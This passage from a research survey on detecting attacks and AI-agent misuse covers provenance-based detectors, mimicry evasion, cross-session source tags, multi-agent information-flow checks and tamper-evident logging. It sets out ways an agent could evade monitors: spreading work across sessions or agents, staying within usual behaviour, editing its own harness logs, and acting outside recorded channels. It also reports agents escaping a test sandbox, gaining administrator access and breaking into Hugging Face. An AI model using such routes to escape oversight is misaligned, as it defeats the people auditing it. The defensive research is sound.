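Event time and observation time can differ a lot. Uber's sensor collects agent sessions once an hour, so a record may arrive nearly an hour after the event. A detector that grouped these records into 15-minute windows by arrival time would put a whole hour of work into one window.

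Event times from different machines are also hard to compare, because the machines' clocks disagree. Two timestamps establish which event came first only if they differ by more than the sum of the two clocks' possible errors. If each clock is accurate to within 5 seconds, a difference of 12 seconds is enough, but a difference of 8 seconds is not. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% had clocks within 10 seconds of a reference clock.

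Of 160 papers checked in full, none gives a number for the clock difference that remains after synchronisation. Some older systems for combining alerts, nearly all from 2000 to 2006, at least required synchronised clocks or allowed for some drift. Current provenance-based detectors give no bound on this difference. Among 52 papers on detectors that use host records, four describe a condition on the order in which records arrive, and none specifies when its conclusions still hold if records are late or missing.

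The sample was broad, but nobody repeated the coding independently, and the authors used AI to search the papers. They also disclose that they run a company that develops software for reasoning about time. Still, it is easy to check whether a number is missing, and one counterexample would refute the finding.

Clock errors are probably a smaller problem for slow attacks than this finding suggests. A ten-second error won't reverse the order of two steps that happened a week apart. The errors matter more within each step, for example when a monitor has to match an agent's command on one machine to a process on another within a few seconds.

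A harder problem over long periods is establishing that two steps belong to the same attack. Heinzl and Nissl discuss an intruder who reads a credential on one machine, uses it to log in to another, and later sends data out from there. The logs contain the read, the login and the transfer, but they don't establish that the login used the credential from the first machine, or that the data came from that machine. None of the provenance-based systems they compared defines exactly what would make such a series of events one attack.

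### ANCHOR

ANCHOR tries to connect the steps of an attack by carrying findings from one window to the next. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He et al., 2026) describes it as an investigator that builds up a case. Its method has three main parts.

ANCHOR first picks out unusual events in 15-minute windows. Like KAIROS, it looks for interactions whose type it failed to predict, but it sets a separate threshold for each type because some are much harder to predict than others. On one recording, the median prediction error was about 0.08 for reading a file and 6.48 for receiving network data. Replacing ANCHOR's method with a single threshold and a simpler measure of rarity raised the number of harmless windows flagged on that recording from 0 to 124.

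ANCHOR then links windows that share a rare combination of an entity, a type of interaction and a role. For example, if a process often reads files but almost never executes one, only its executions would count as rare. Windows with the same rare combination go into one queue, even if they are a night apart. If the gap between two windows is short, such as 30 minutes, ANCHOR also includes the quiet windows between them.

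A language model then examines each suspicious process and its immediate neighbours in the graph. It receives examples of normal behaviour on that system, a list of risky file accesses, and any earlier findings from the same queue. It labels the activity as likely benign, suspicious or highly suspicious. If the label is suspicious, ANCHOR checks whether each object involved is familiar. An unfamiliar object raises the label to highly suspicious. Otherwise, the model judges the activity again with the extra information.

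ANCHOR adds only highly suspicious findings to its Attack-Tracking Cache, which also stores a running summary and the attack stages found so far. This keeps an early wrong guess from influencing everything that follows, but it also discards weak evidence. If the model found every step of a slow attack only mildly suspicious, the cache would stay empty, and ANCHOR would examine the tenth step no more closely than the first. The findings it does carry forward are validated only by a model's confidence, since no person has to confirm them.

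Zheng and colleagues tested ANCHOR on six recordings from DARPA's 2018 and 2019 exercises. They counted how many attack windows it selected and how many known traces of the attack, such as malicious files and addresses, appeared in its final report:

| Recording | Attack windows selected | Harmless windows selected | Traces recovered | Traces placed in the right stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS 2018 (FreeBSD) | 4 of 4 | 0 of 177 | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
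| CADETS 2019 (FreeBSD) | 12 of 12 | 11 of 245 | 13 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| THEIA 2018 (Linux) | 7 of 10 | 1 of 215 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| THEIA 2019 (Linux) | 2 of 2 | 3 of 183 | 10 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| ClearScope 2018 (Android) | 5 of 5 | 8 of 115 | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| ClearScope 2019 (Android) | 18 of 18 | 13 of 268 | 7 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

ANCHOR selected 48 of the 51 attack windows. KAIROS selected 36 when the researchers reran it with the same labels. The researchers had added 14 of the 51 attack windows to the existing labels, based on DARPA's official reports.

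The written reports were less reliable. Across all six recordings, ANCHOR recovered 54 of the 84 traces and put 31 in the right stage. ANCHOR still did better than OCR-APT, an earlier system in which a language model judges each piece of evidence separately. With the same model, OCR-APT recovered 7 of the 16 traces on CADETS 2018 and 5 of the 7 on THEIA 2018. But most of ANCHOR's advantage seems to come from its examples of normal behaviour. When the researchers added its components one at a time, these examples improved recovery the most, and the cache, added last, gave a smaller gain.

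The clearest evidence for the cache comes from an attack in the CADETS 2019 recording that paused one evening and resumed the next morning. ANCHOR examined 23 windows, found attack evidence in 14, and combined both days into one case. When the intruder began using a new address on the second day, ANCHOR added that address to the existing case as a control channel.

ANCHOR failed to link three windows, all in THEIA 2018. One covered a quiet period that left little evidence. The other two contained obvious malicious activity, but the programs and files had changed since the previous stage, so ANCHOR found no rare combination to connect them to the rest. A person reading both windows might have made the connection.

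ANCHOR is also affordable for a single system. A full day's investigation cost $0.67 on CADETS 2018 and $1.31 on THEIA 2018. At a dollar a day per machine, a bank with 20,000 machines would spend $20,000 a day. The evaluation covered only two to four days of each recording. It showed that ANCHOR can continue an investigation from one day to the next, but nobody has tested it on an attack that lasts for weeks.

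### What persists between an agent's sessions

An agent's context window normally ends with the session, which might seem to make slow attacks harder. But many agents now keep other things. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, study agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, which run permanently under their owner's account. Four things can outlast a session:

- **Memory:** notes that the agent saves and retrieves later.
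- **Skills:** stored instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent loads when a task calls for them. Some agents write their own.
- **Files:** including settings that other programs read.
- **Scheduled tasks:** jobs that run at a set time, possibly without the agent or the user.

An outsider's text can therefore enter in one session and take effect in another, even if the person who wrote it is no longer in contact with the agent.

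A monitor that reads one session at a time loses this link. Uber's ADR system rebuilds individual sessions, and each alert is about one session. In the example with the saved note, the March session contains a ticket and a note, but nothing harmful happens. The April session contains a legitimate request, a retrieved note and a file sent to an unfamiliar address. The April record may include the note's text without showing that it came from a stranger's ticket, so the note looks like information the agent already had.

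The operating system's log has the opposite problem. If the agent keeps all its notes in one database file, every session reads and writes that file. A backward trace from April therefore reaches every earlier session, much as a shared command history connects every shell on a Linux machine. To find the ticket, a monitor needs a record of where each note came from.

### Source tags that survive storage

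Maloyan and Namiot propose attaching that record to the note itself. Each piece of incoming text gets a source tag made up of the channel it arrived through, the person or account that sent it, and the device. The software around the model sets the tag, and the model cannot change it. When the agent saves, summarises or combines text, the result inherits the tags:

tags of a new item = all the tags of everything that went into it

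The software stores the tags with the item and restores them when the agent retrieves it. NeuroTaint also keeps labels in an agent's memory but analyses them after the run. Maloyan and Namiot instead want a gate that checks the tags before the agent sends a message, runs a command, creates a scheduled task or does anything else with lasting effects. The gate allows the action if every tag belongs to a source the owner trusts, or if the owner has approved that exact action. An approval works once, expires, and has to arrive through a channel the model cannot write to.

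In April, the agent's context would contain the user's request, with the user's tag, and the note, with the tag of the ticket's author. The gate would detect the untrusted source and stop the agent from sending the file unless the user approved. Rewording the note would make no difference, because the text of the agent's command inherits the tags of everything in its context. The delay would make no difference either, because the tags do not weaken over time.

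The label creep described earlier is a serious drawback of this design. An agent that reads email all day might constantly interrupt its owner to ask for approval. Because notes keep their tags, a single old note could also cause these interruptions in a new session with nothing else suspicious in it.

Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate lets through only actions with trusted sources or a valid approval, but the proof depends on seven assumptions. One is that every read and write of a tagged item passes through one of ten checkpoints in the software. Their code connects five of the ten, around the creation of scheduled tasks, and they ran 42 tests on it and related parts. They say they are not presenting a deployed system or a measurement. They plan a study that would include 50 ordinary tasks to measure how much useful work the gate prevents.

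Even a perfect gate would mainly help against hijacking. Suppose an agent acting on its own aims saves a note for a later session, and everything in its context came from its owner. The note has only trusted tags, so the gate allows the actions that follow from it. A mistake carried from one session to the next would also pass. Detecting either would require a monitor that compares behaviour across sessions, as ANCHOR does across windows. However, ANCHOR's recordings contain no AI agents.

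### How long the records last

An investigator can trace an attack back only as far as the oldest surviving record. Li and colleagues report that Uber keeps its agent records for 13 months. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Many agents would fall outside the high-risk category. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

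Suppose an agent saves a note from a ticket in January and investigators discover the resulting harm in September. With six months of logs, they could trace the harm to sessions that used the note, but they would need a longer record, such as 13 months, to reach the session that created it and the ticket itself. If they had only six months of logs, a source tag on the note would still identify the ticket system and the sender, though not what the ticket said. The tag takes up very little space and can be kept after the logs are deleted.

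Keeping agent records for longer also creates risks, because they contain whatever people typed into their prompts, including passwords. Uber encrypts the records in transit, removes secrets where it can, and gives only security staff access. Removing secrets makes the archive less dangerous if someone steals it, but it may also leave an investigator unable to tell which key an agent sent out.

A long archive also doesn't help detection if no monitor reads across it. Uber can search 13 months of history after an alert, but the alert has to come from something suspicious within one session. When a search finds no earlier step, the reliability of that result depends on how complete the records are. Heinzl and Nissl point out that failing to derive an event from a log doesn't establish that it never happened. For example, a log that begins in March can't show whether there was a suspicious ticket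 in January.

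## Mimicry: harmful behaviour that looks normal

Even with complete records going back years, a detector can miss mimicry, in which every step of an attack looks normal. Suppose a detector has learned that a company's web server reads certain files, writes to a log and exchanges data with many outside addresses. It would detect an intruder who took over the server and started an unfamiliar program, but it might miss one who stole data while keeping to the server's usual kinds of activity.

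Mimicry overlaps with "living off the land", in which an intruder uses programs already on the machine, such as remote administration tools, instead of bringing new ones. This leaves no foreign program to find, but the activity can still look unusual, for instance when an accountant's laptop runs an administration tool for the first time. It is mimicry only if the intruder's use of the tool also matches what the detector treats as normal for that machine.

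Mimicry is also distinct from slow attacks and from falsified logs. Heinzl and Nissl point out that behaviour can evade a detector even when it is recorded accurately, whereas deleting or altering records leaves a log that no longer matches what happened. Protecting the log therefore doesn't help against mimicry, because the log is already accurate and the detector has misjudged the behaviour it records.

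### From system calls to graphs

Wagner and Soto introduced the idea of a mimicry attack in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* in 2002, when most detectors modelled the system calls of individual programs. They developed a theoretical framework to evaluate how well a detector withstands such attacks, and showed by experiment that one published detector was vulnerable to them.

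In 2023, Goyal, Han and colleagues showed that an attacker could consistently evade the provenance-based detectors they evaluated without changing the underlying attack. They succeeded even though provenance graphs might seem to make mimicry harder, since an attacker would have to make a process's surroundings look normal as well as the process itself.

Written rules are not a safe alternative to learned detection. Heinzl and Nissl cite an analysis of public detection rules in which small changes let attacks evade many of the rules. They conclude that neither learned nor rule-based detection was robust by construction in the settings researchers had evaluated.

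### MirGuard

*MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tried to build resistance to mimicry into the training. The system makes altered copies of harmless provenance graphs by adding, removing or changing nodes and edges, within rules about what is possible on a real machine. For example, a file cannot send data to a network address by itself.

MirGuard then learns to give two altered copies of the same graph similar embeddings, and to give unrelated graphs different ones. This is called contrastive learning. It groups the embeddings of harmless behaviour into clusters and scores new behaviour as follows:

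score = distance to the nearest cluster centre / average such distance in training

A score above a set threshold raises an alert. The design should resist mimicry because superficial changes to the graph barely change an embedding, which makes it hard for an attacker to move a harmful node into a harmless cluster.

Sang and colleagues tested MirGuard and three earlier detectors with five kinds of alteration based on published attacks. Three kinds affected the data under examination and two affected the training data. Each row of the table gives the lowest F1 score across the five kinds:

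| Share altered | ThreaTrace | MAGIC | FLASH | MirGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.949 | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| 10% | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.931 |
| 20% | 0.739 | 0.740 | 0.668 | 0.932 |
| 50% | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.522 | 0.872 |

MirGuard's worst result implies that it missed about 13% of the malicious nodes, compared with less than 1% before the alterations. The 50% tests are severe, since changing so much of a graph would be difficult on a real machine and would leave its own traces. Contrastive learning seems to account for much of the gain. Replacing it with any of three other learning methods lowered F1 under a 20% alteration from 0.96 to between 0.64 and 0.84.

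However, the test did not use attacks designed against MirGuard. The alterations came from earlier studies and resembled the ones MirGuard was trained on. Four of MirGuard's seven authors had previously published an evasion study, so they were well placed to look for weaknesses specific to MirGuard, but the paper reports no attempt to do so.

### ProvFusion

*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents ProvFusion, which gives each node three scores. The first measures how unusual the node's name, path or command is. The second ignores names and measures how unusual its pattern of connections is. The third measures how poorly the system predicted the node's interactions, much as KAIROS does. ProvFusion converts each score into a rank among harmless nodes, so 0.99 means more unusual than 99% of them. Seven simple detectors then combine the ranks in different ways, and ProvFusion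 flags a node if at least four of them flag it.

ProvFusion is based on the idea that behaviour that looks ordinary from one angle may stand out from another. Yang and colleagues replayed the 2023 mimicry attack at three strengths against a recording with 68 malicious nodes. Without the attack, ProvFusion flagged 24 of these and one harmless node. At the greatest strength, it flagged 22 malicious nodes and 34 harmless ones, so its precision fell from 96% to 39%.

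Yang and colleagues write that the attack hid none of the malicious nodes, but their results show two fewer detections. They attribute the extra false alarms to the disguise, which the detector flagged as unusual because it examines small details. These alarms could help an analyst if they lead to the real attack, but they also create more work.

Again, the attack used in the test was not adapted to the new defence. The 2023 attack targeted detectors that compare whole sections of a graph, whereas ProvFusion examines individual nodes and interactions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks are a poor test of a system like theirs, and name adaptive evasion as the next challenge.

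An attack that ProvFusion missed in its ordinary tests may be more informative. ProvFusion detected 16 of 17 staged attacks and missed one that involved an Android app, although nobody had designed that attack to defeat it. One node in the attack ranked 0.994 for its connections but only 0.401 for its attributes and 0.390 for its interactions. Because the node looked unusual on only one of the three measures, it didn't get enough votes. Yang and colleagues say a slightly lower threshold could have caught the attack, since another of its nodes fell just short.

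### ProvAgent

The detector in *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) learns how each named program, file name and network port usually behaves. It raises an alert if, for example, a process called nginx, a web server, starts to behave like a program that searches for files.

For each identity c, ProvAgent finds the centre μ of its harmless embeddings and a radius R that encloses 98% of them. A new node with embedding z that claims identity c is suspicious if either condition holds:

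- The distance from z to μ is greater than R.
- The centre of some other identity is closer to z than μ is.

This should make disguise harder, because behaviour has to be normal for the particular program as well as for the machine as a whole. Borrowed behaviour that doesn't fit the program should increase suspicion. But some programs behave almost identically at a low level. ProvAgent confuses `mv`, which moves files, with `sleep`, which only waits, and such confusions cause most of its false alarms.

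Yan and colleagues replayed the 2023 attack on the CADETS 2018 recording and describe detection as stable, but they show the result only in a chart, without counts. In the ordinary test on that recording, the detector flagged 19 malicious nodes and 1,941 harmless ones. If detection was stable, about 99% of the flagged nodes were still false alarms. ProvAgent passes the flagged nodes to a group of language models for further investigation. The attack was not adapted to the defence in this test either.

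### What a replayed attack can establish

*From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) describes another detector, SHIELD, which uses a language model to classify suspicious nodes and write an account of the attack. SHIELD was also tested against a replayed mimicry attack on the CADETS 2018 recording. Its true detections fell from 15 to 14, and its false alarms rose from 0 to 3.

These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. An old attack may fail against a new detector because the detector is good at resisting mimicry in general, or because the attack exploits a weakness that this detector happens not to have. Replaying the attack can't distinguish these explanations, and testing more detectors on the same recording doesn't help much. An opponent who knows the defence would look for the weaknesses it does have.

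In a stricter test, the attacker knows about the defence and can adjust after each failure. *Whetstones* (2026) measures a defence against malware trained to adapt in this way, and reports a capture rate of 93%. The researchers built the malware themselves and call it the strongest they could make, but acknowledge that the result depends on how they configured its training. A more capable attacker might do better, so even an adaptive test shows only how well a defence works against the attackers used in the test.

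### Ways an agent's behaviour could escape notice

Researchers who work on agents raise five broad classes of evasion. The evidence for them comes from benchmarks, constructed scenarios and comparisons with host intrusion, and not from incidents in ordinary use:

| Class | Evidence for agents | Defensive check |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within usual behaviour | Shown in a case study, otherwise inferred from host detectors | Compare actions with the user's task and with fixed limits |
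| Dividing work among agents | Tested on benchmarks | Join the agents' records and judge the whole path |
| Spreading work over time | Tested in constructed scenarios, but inferred for attacks lasting weeks | Keep source labels on stored text and compare sessions |
| Acting where no record is kept | Inferred from known gaps in recording | Hold or refuse actions that bypass the recorded channel |
| Influencing the model that judges the record | Tested on benchmarks | Have the model collect evidence and fixed rules decide |

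The case study in the first row is He and colleagues' email assistant, where an attack and an ordinary reply followed the same route. Sequeira and Iqbal list mimicry as an open problem for Agent-Sentry, because a harmful run may resemble a harmless one in both structure and meaning. They suggest adding information about the agent's permissions and company rules such as spending limits. A monitor doesn't learn these from past behaviour, so imitating that behaviour wouldn't help an attacker get, say, a $6,000 payment past a $5,000 limit.

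*TraceAegis* (2025) shows why such outside information may be necessary. Its detector learns from thousands of harmless sequences of tool calls, then looks for steps that are out of order or whose meaning doesn't fit. These checks can catch a clumsy hijacking, but not a harmful run whose steps have the expected order and plausible content.

### When only the joined record reveals the harm

Harmful work divided among several agents can look innocent at every step, as in AScope's example of the stolen key. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that follows the information across all the agents. It attaches labels to the user's request and carries them through each message, delegation and tool result. Of the seven default labels, two mark protected information, four mark risky actions such as sending data out or running code, and one marks attempts to override the agents'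 instructions.

SafeFlow lets low-risk steps go ahead but holds irreversible ones until it has checked the whole path. It releases a held action only if the task requires it, the target is authorised, and the path matches no forbidden pattern, such as a credential flowing to an outside address. A language model collects the evidence for these checks, but fixed rules make the decision, and the model can't remove a label.

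Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks. Without a defence, 69.3% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 12.7% with SafeFlow. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from about 95% to 91%. In an audit of 86 harmful cases that looked acceptable when examined step by step, SafeFlow blocked 68.

The clearest evidence that joining the records helps comes from an experiment that changed only how much of the history SafeFlow used to interpret each step. Attacks succeeded 25.4% of the time when it used only local evidence and 12.4% when it used everything that had led to the step. The comparison with rival defences is less fair because the best of them, which let 27.5% of attacks succeed, examined only prompts and pending actions, while SafeFlow used the full record.

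SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful task. The workflows had only three to ten nodes, so the results don't show how well SafeFlow would track information through a much larger group of agents.

Unlike the three host defences, SafeFlow was tested against attacks that targeted the evidence it relies on. In three such tests, 20.9% to 24.5% of attacks succeeded. This is nearly double the ordinary rate, but without a defence at least 84% succeeded. A determined opponent could probably devise stronger attacks. A general-purpose jailbreak, which is wording meant to get a model past its safety training, raised the success rate to 32.3% without targeting SafeFlow. An opponent who knew the defence could use one too, so 24.5% underestimates the worst case.

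Attempts to influence the judging model had less effect. Dai and colleagues placed three kinds of misleading text in documents the model would read, and attacks then succeeded 14.1% to 15.4% of the time. The fixed rules probably helped, since misleading the model isn't enough to authorise an action. But the rules still rely on evidence from the model, which recovered the dangerous path in about 85% of cases, down from 92%.

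SafeFlow is weakest where the record has gaps. If the link between reading a file and sending an email is missing, its checker treats them as two unrelated, acceptable events. Dai and colleagues therefore require every tool call to pass through trusted software that records it first and holds any call it can't classify. This requirement does not cover components that bypass the software.

### Legitimate access and the stated task

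An agent already has legitimate access, so much of its misuse could consist of steps it takes every day. This makes mimicry a more serious problem for agents than for most programs that host detectors monitor.

ProvAgent's identity check would probably work less well on a coding agent than on a web server. A web server has a fairly narrow job, so a search through private files stands out. A coding agent's job includes reading files, writing and running programs, and contacting outside services. Any region wide enough to enclose 98% of that behaviour would probably enclose many harmful actions too. The agent also has no false identity to expose, because it really is the program its owner installed. This is an inference from ProvAgent's design, since Yan and colleagues tested it on host recordings, not on agents.

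However, a monitor can compare an agent's actions with its stated task, while a host detector has no such task to compare against. An attacker imitating a web server only has to match the server's past behaviour, but a misused agent also has to fit the current request. This comparison helps less when the request itself requires a sensitive step, such as using a key to update a server. The monitor then has to check where the agent used the key.

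Comparing an agent's actions with the user's request is a strong check for hijacking. An outsider who plants text in a document often can't know what the user will ask the agent to do, so the harmful steps may not fit the request. The planted text can also leave a trail back to an untrusted source. These clues are weaker when the agent does the same job every day. An outsider can guess that an invoice agent will be paying invoices, and a false invoice may lead to a payment in which every step is normal and only the account number is wrong. A list of approved accounts that the agent can't change would catch this better than a model of the agent's behaviour.

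An agent acting on its own aims knows the request and can choose when to act. It could wait for a task that already requires the access it wants, and comparing its actions with the task would then reveal little. Source labels don't help much either, because no outsider's text is involved. The agent may also supply part of the record, as when it reports its own sources to Agent-Sentry. Sequeira and Iqbal suggest having a separate model report the sources instead. Agent-Sentry and SafeFlow were tested on malicious instructions or requests, so we can only infer how well they would work against an agent with its own aims.

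Some checks, such as SafeFlow's rule against sending a credential to an unauthorised address, apply whether an agent has been hijacked or is acting for itself. Narrow permissions also reduce what an agent can hide inside ordinary work. If an agent that summarises tickets has no permission to open key files, it can't steal a key from them while appearing to do its job.

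## Whether the record itself can be trusted

Mimicry fools a detector that has an accurate record, but sometimes the record itself is wrong. Every monitor described so far relies on its logs to include every relevant event and only events that happened. If the log lacks the entry for opening the key file, the support ticket's graph has no path from the key to the outside address, and even a perfect detector would find nothing. A false entry could lead an investigator to the wrong document or the wrong agent.

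### What detector papers assume

Heinzl and Nissl checked what 38 papers on provenance-era detectors state about whether the record can be trusted. Of these, 28 declare the kernel, the recorder or the stored logs trustworthy, rely on the recording system's guarantees, or put manipulation out of scope. None states which of its conclusions would still hold if someone deleted, delayed or forged records.

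Other researchers work on secure logging, but none of the audited detectors takes the resulting guarantees into account. Even with a trustworthy kernel, a log may be incomplete, because the recorder can lose entries when the machine is overloaded. Researchers who investigate attacks after the fact are somewhat more cautious. Eight of the 20 investigation papers in the audit also assume that the kernel can be trusted, while one assumes that the intruder already controls the operating system, so its method inspects the machine from the software layer beneath it.

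How much tampering matters depends on what the attacker can change. Heinzl and Nissl distinguish attackers who can change a file's dates, those who can delete or delay single records, those who control one recorder or machine, and those who control every recorder. If an attacker changes only a file's date, a trusted audit log still has the real time of the last write, and the mismatch may expose the change. If the attacker controls every recorder, the records alone can't establish that an unrecorded event took place.

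### A correct calculation from a false record

A detector can also be "correct" in several senses. Heinzl and Nissl separate four levels of guarantee, which look like this for the support ticket:

| Level | What it guarantees | Support ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rule has one exact meaning | A "leak" is a path from a key file to an unapproved address |
| Evaluation | The program applies the rule correctly | It finds every such path in the graph |
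| Certificate | Someone else can check a single result | The alert lists the events and the rule behind it |
| Correspondence | The result describes what happened | The script really did open the key file and contact the address |

The first three can all hold while the fourth fails. A program proven to find every path in any graph would still miss the theft if the log lacked one entry. A proof about the program cannot establish correspondence, which depends on the recorders and on who could interfere with them.

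A log must be more complete to support a reassuring finding than an alarming one. If an alert reports a path from the key to the address, a true record that arrives late can't remove that path. But a single late record can disprove an investigator's conclusion that the agent opened only one private file or that nothing left the machine.

### Who writes an agent's logs

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, start from the position that "the record is produced by the suspects". How far this is true depends on who writes each log, where it is stored, and whether the agent's own permissions reach it:

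| Record | Who writes it | Where it is stored | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness log | The software around the model | Often the user's own machine | Often, if the agent can run commands as that user |
| Kernel events | The operating system | The same machine, unless it sends copies elsewhere | Normally only with administrator rights |
| A service's log | The company that runs the service | That company's machines | Normally not |

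Harness logs are the easiest records for an agent to reach. The sensor that Li and colleagues built for Uber reads conversations from files that coding tools keep on employees' laptops. An agent that runs commands under the employee's account may well have permission to change those files, and the sensor can take up to an hour to copy them. This matters little for honest mistakes, but it is a serious weakness if an agent is pursuing its own aims.

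The kernel records a program's actions regardless of what the program reports about itself, and an ordinary account normally can't edit that record. This protection ends if the agent gains administrator rights. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident describes agents that left a cybersecurity test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of them gained administrator access to the machines their sandboxes ran on. The tests used reduced safeguards, but with agents this capable, it is no longer safe to assume by default that the kernel can be trusted.

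An agent usually cannot alter an outside service's log, but the log covers only the service's side of the exchange. The ticket service's log can show which account fetched a ticket and when, but not what the agent did with it. The service's operator may also have reasons to withhold or change the log.

### Why agreement between records matters

Suppose each of two logs has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong about an event. If they fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 400. If the same administrator account can change both, the chance may be close to 1 in 20. Copying a harness log to a second server protects it against later edits, but the copy isn't independent evidence, because it repeats any mistake in the original.

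Comparing the two logs can also reveal problems that neither would show alone. If the kernel log contains a process with no matching command in the harness log, either the recording failed or something acted outside the harness.

The July break-in shows how records from two organisations can support each other. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had rebuilt the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was responsible. Four days later, while investigating an alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had independently found the same third-party account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate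 its key findings.

It is less clear how complete Hugging Face's record was. The company described its data as the full log of the attacker's actions. But Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, quotes the software developer Brian Kuan as saying that Hugging Face itself said it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. The two statements may refer to different logs.

Sometimes only one side notices an intrusion. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives more detail on the break-ins at three organisations mentioned earlier. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only when it reviewed its test transcripts in late July. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't detected the activity. The evidence had been there for months without being properly checked, and Anthropic says that it and its testing partner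 could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

### The model's reasoning as testimony

Anthropic's transcripts also contain the reasoning that the models wrote as they worked. A model's account of its own reasons can be wrong, so an investigator should treat this text as evidence rather than established fact. Sardianos and colleagues cite research showing that such accounts become even less reliable when training rewards a model for satisfying a monitor.

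Anthropic reports that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. In most of the runs, the models wrote that they believed the systems they had reached were part of a simulation. Some facts outside their written reasoning support the claim that they believed this. The instructions had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and one model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real. However, an older model recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and continued anyway, although in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Unflattering passages like these are probably more credible, since a model trying to look innocent would have little reason to write them.

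The transcripts point more to mistakes than to hidden aims, but Anthropic was judging its own models. It said it was talking with METR, an independent evaluator, about a review with access to all the transcripts.

HANSARD would keep such reasoning in the graph as a document that the agent produced, but would not let it create causal edges. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) leave it out of their log. They argue that the format varies between models, that the text raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid recording it. HANSARD's rule seems better for investigations, because an unreliable statement can still provide leads. Without the reasoning, Anthropic would have found it much harder to tell a mistaken belief from indifference to the rules.

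### What a hash chain can show

Tamper-evident logging makes later changes to a record detectable. It usually relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from some data. Even a small change to the data gives a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record includes the fingerprint of the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and hᵢ is the fingerprint of record i. With invented four-character fingerprints, the support ticket might give this chain:

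| Record | Action | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetched the ticket | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Opened the key file | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Posted the summary | b204 | 59fa |

If someone changes record 2 to "Opened the manual", its fingerprint changes from b204 and no longer matches record 3. But someone who controls the whole file could recompute every later fingerprint and produce a new chain with no visible break.

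Kuan's logging package, halo-record, deals with this by having an outside witness regularly store the number of records and the latest fingerprint. A rebuilt chain would no longer end in 59fa after three records, so it wouldn't match the witness's copy. As Zorz points out, a witness that the vendor runs itself proves nothing to the vendor's customers. The argument for an outside witness is sound, though Kuan has a commercial interest in it because he plans to fund his work by selling a witness service.

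Even with a witness, the chain protects only what the software wrote. If the harness never recorded the opening of the key file, the other two records would still link correctly. If the harness recorded it as "Opened the manual", the chain would preserve that false entry as securely as a true one.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and tested a fuller version. Each record covers the action the model proposed, the safety checks and any human approval, the action that ran, and its effects. It also identifies the documents and software involved and any agent that delegated the task.

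The recorder chains the records and groups them into batches, which held 100 records each in the main tests. It repeatedly combines pairs of fingerprints within each batch until one remains, which lets an auditor check a single record without seeing the others. It then combines that fingerprint with the one from the previous batch and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can easily rewrite.

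The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions and measured how often each layer of protection revealed the change:

| Change | Chain only | Chain and batches | With public fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a different version of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

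The chain alone missed changes to the last record, which has no later record to expose them. There were no false alarms. The last row matters most because it covers someone who builds a second, internally consistent log. The high scores in the first two columns depend on the intruder carelessly leaving the other fingerprints unchanged.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. Publishing one fingerprint per batch of 100 events would cost about $2.30 for 100,000 events on a cheaper type of blockchain. If an agent acts once a second, an intruder who takes over the machine could still rewrite up to about 100 seconds of unpublished history. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds and raise the cost to about $23.

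This overhead is low enough that speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. There is less evidence from real agents. The only such data were five programming runs, with 38 events in total, which Bindschaedler and colleagues used to check the overhead. They also state explicitly that they don't aim for a complete record, and an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in the log. They suggest running the recorder in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which code is running, but they haven't built this.

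### Grading the evidence in HANSARD

HANSARD is designed to make some missing records detectable. It places recorders outside the agents' control at five points: calls to a model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegations. Each recorder numbers its entries. If the tool-call recorder has entries 41 and 43, an investigator knows that 42 is missing, though not what it contained. The numbering can't reveal an action that never passed through a recorder.

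Sardianos and colleagues are also concerned about what they call attribution laundering, in which a harmful act is spread over interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them would have changed nothing. To detect it, an investigator replays the event without certain agents. Let v(S) be the reduction in the probability of harm when the agents in S are absent, and let A be the whole group. The synergy residual is:

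ρ = (v(A) − sum of v({a}) over each agent a) / v(A)

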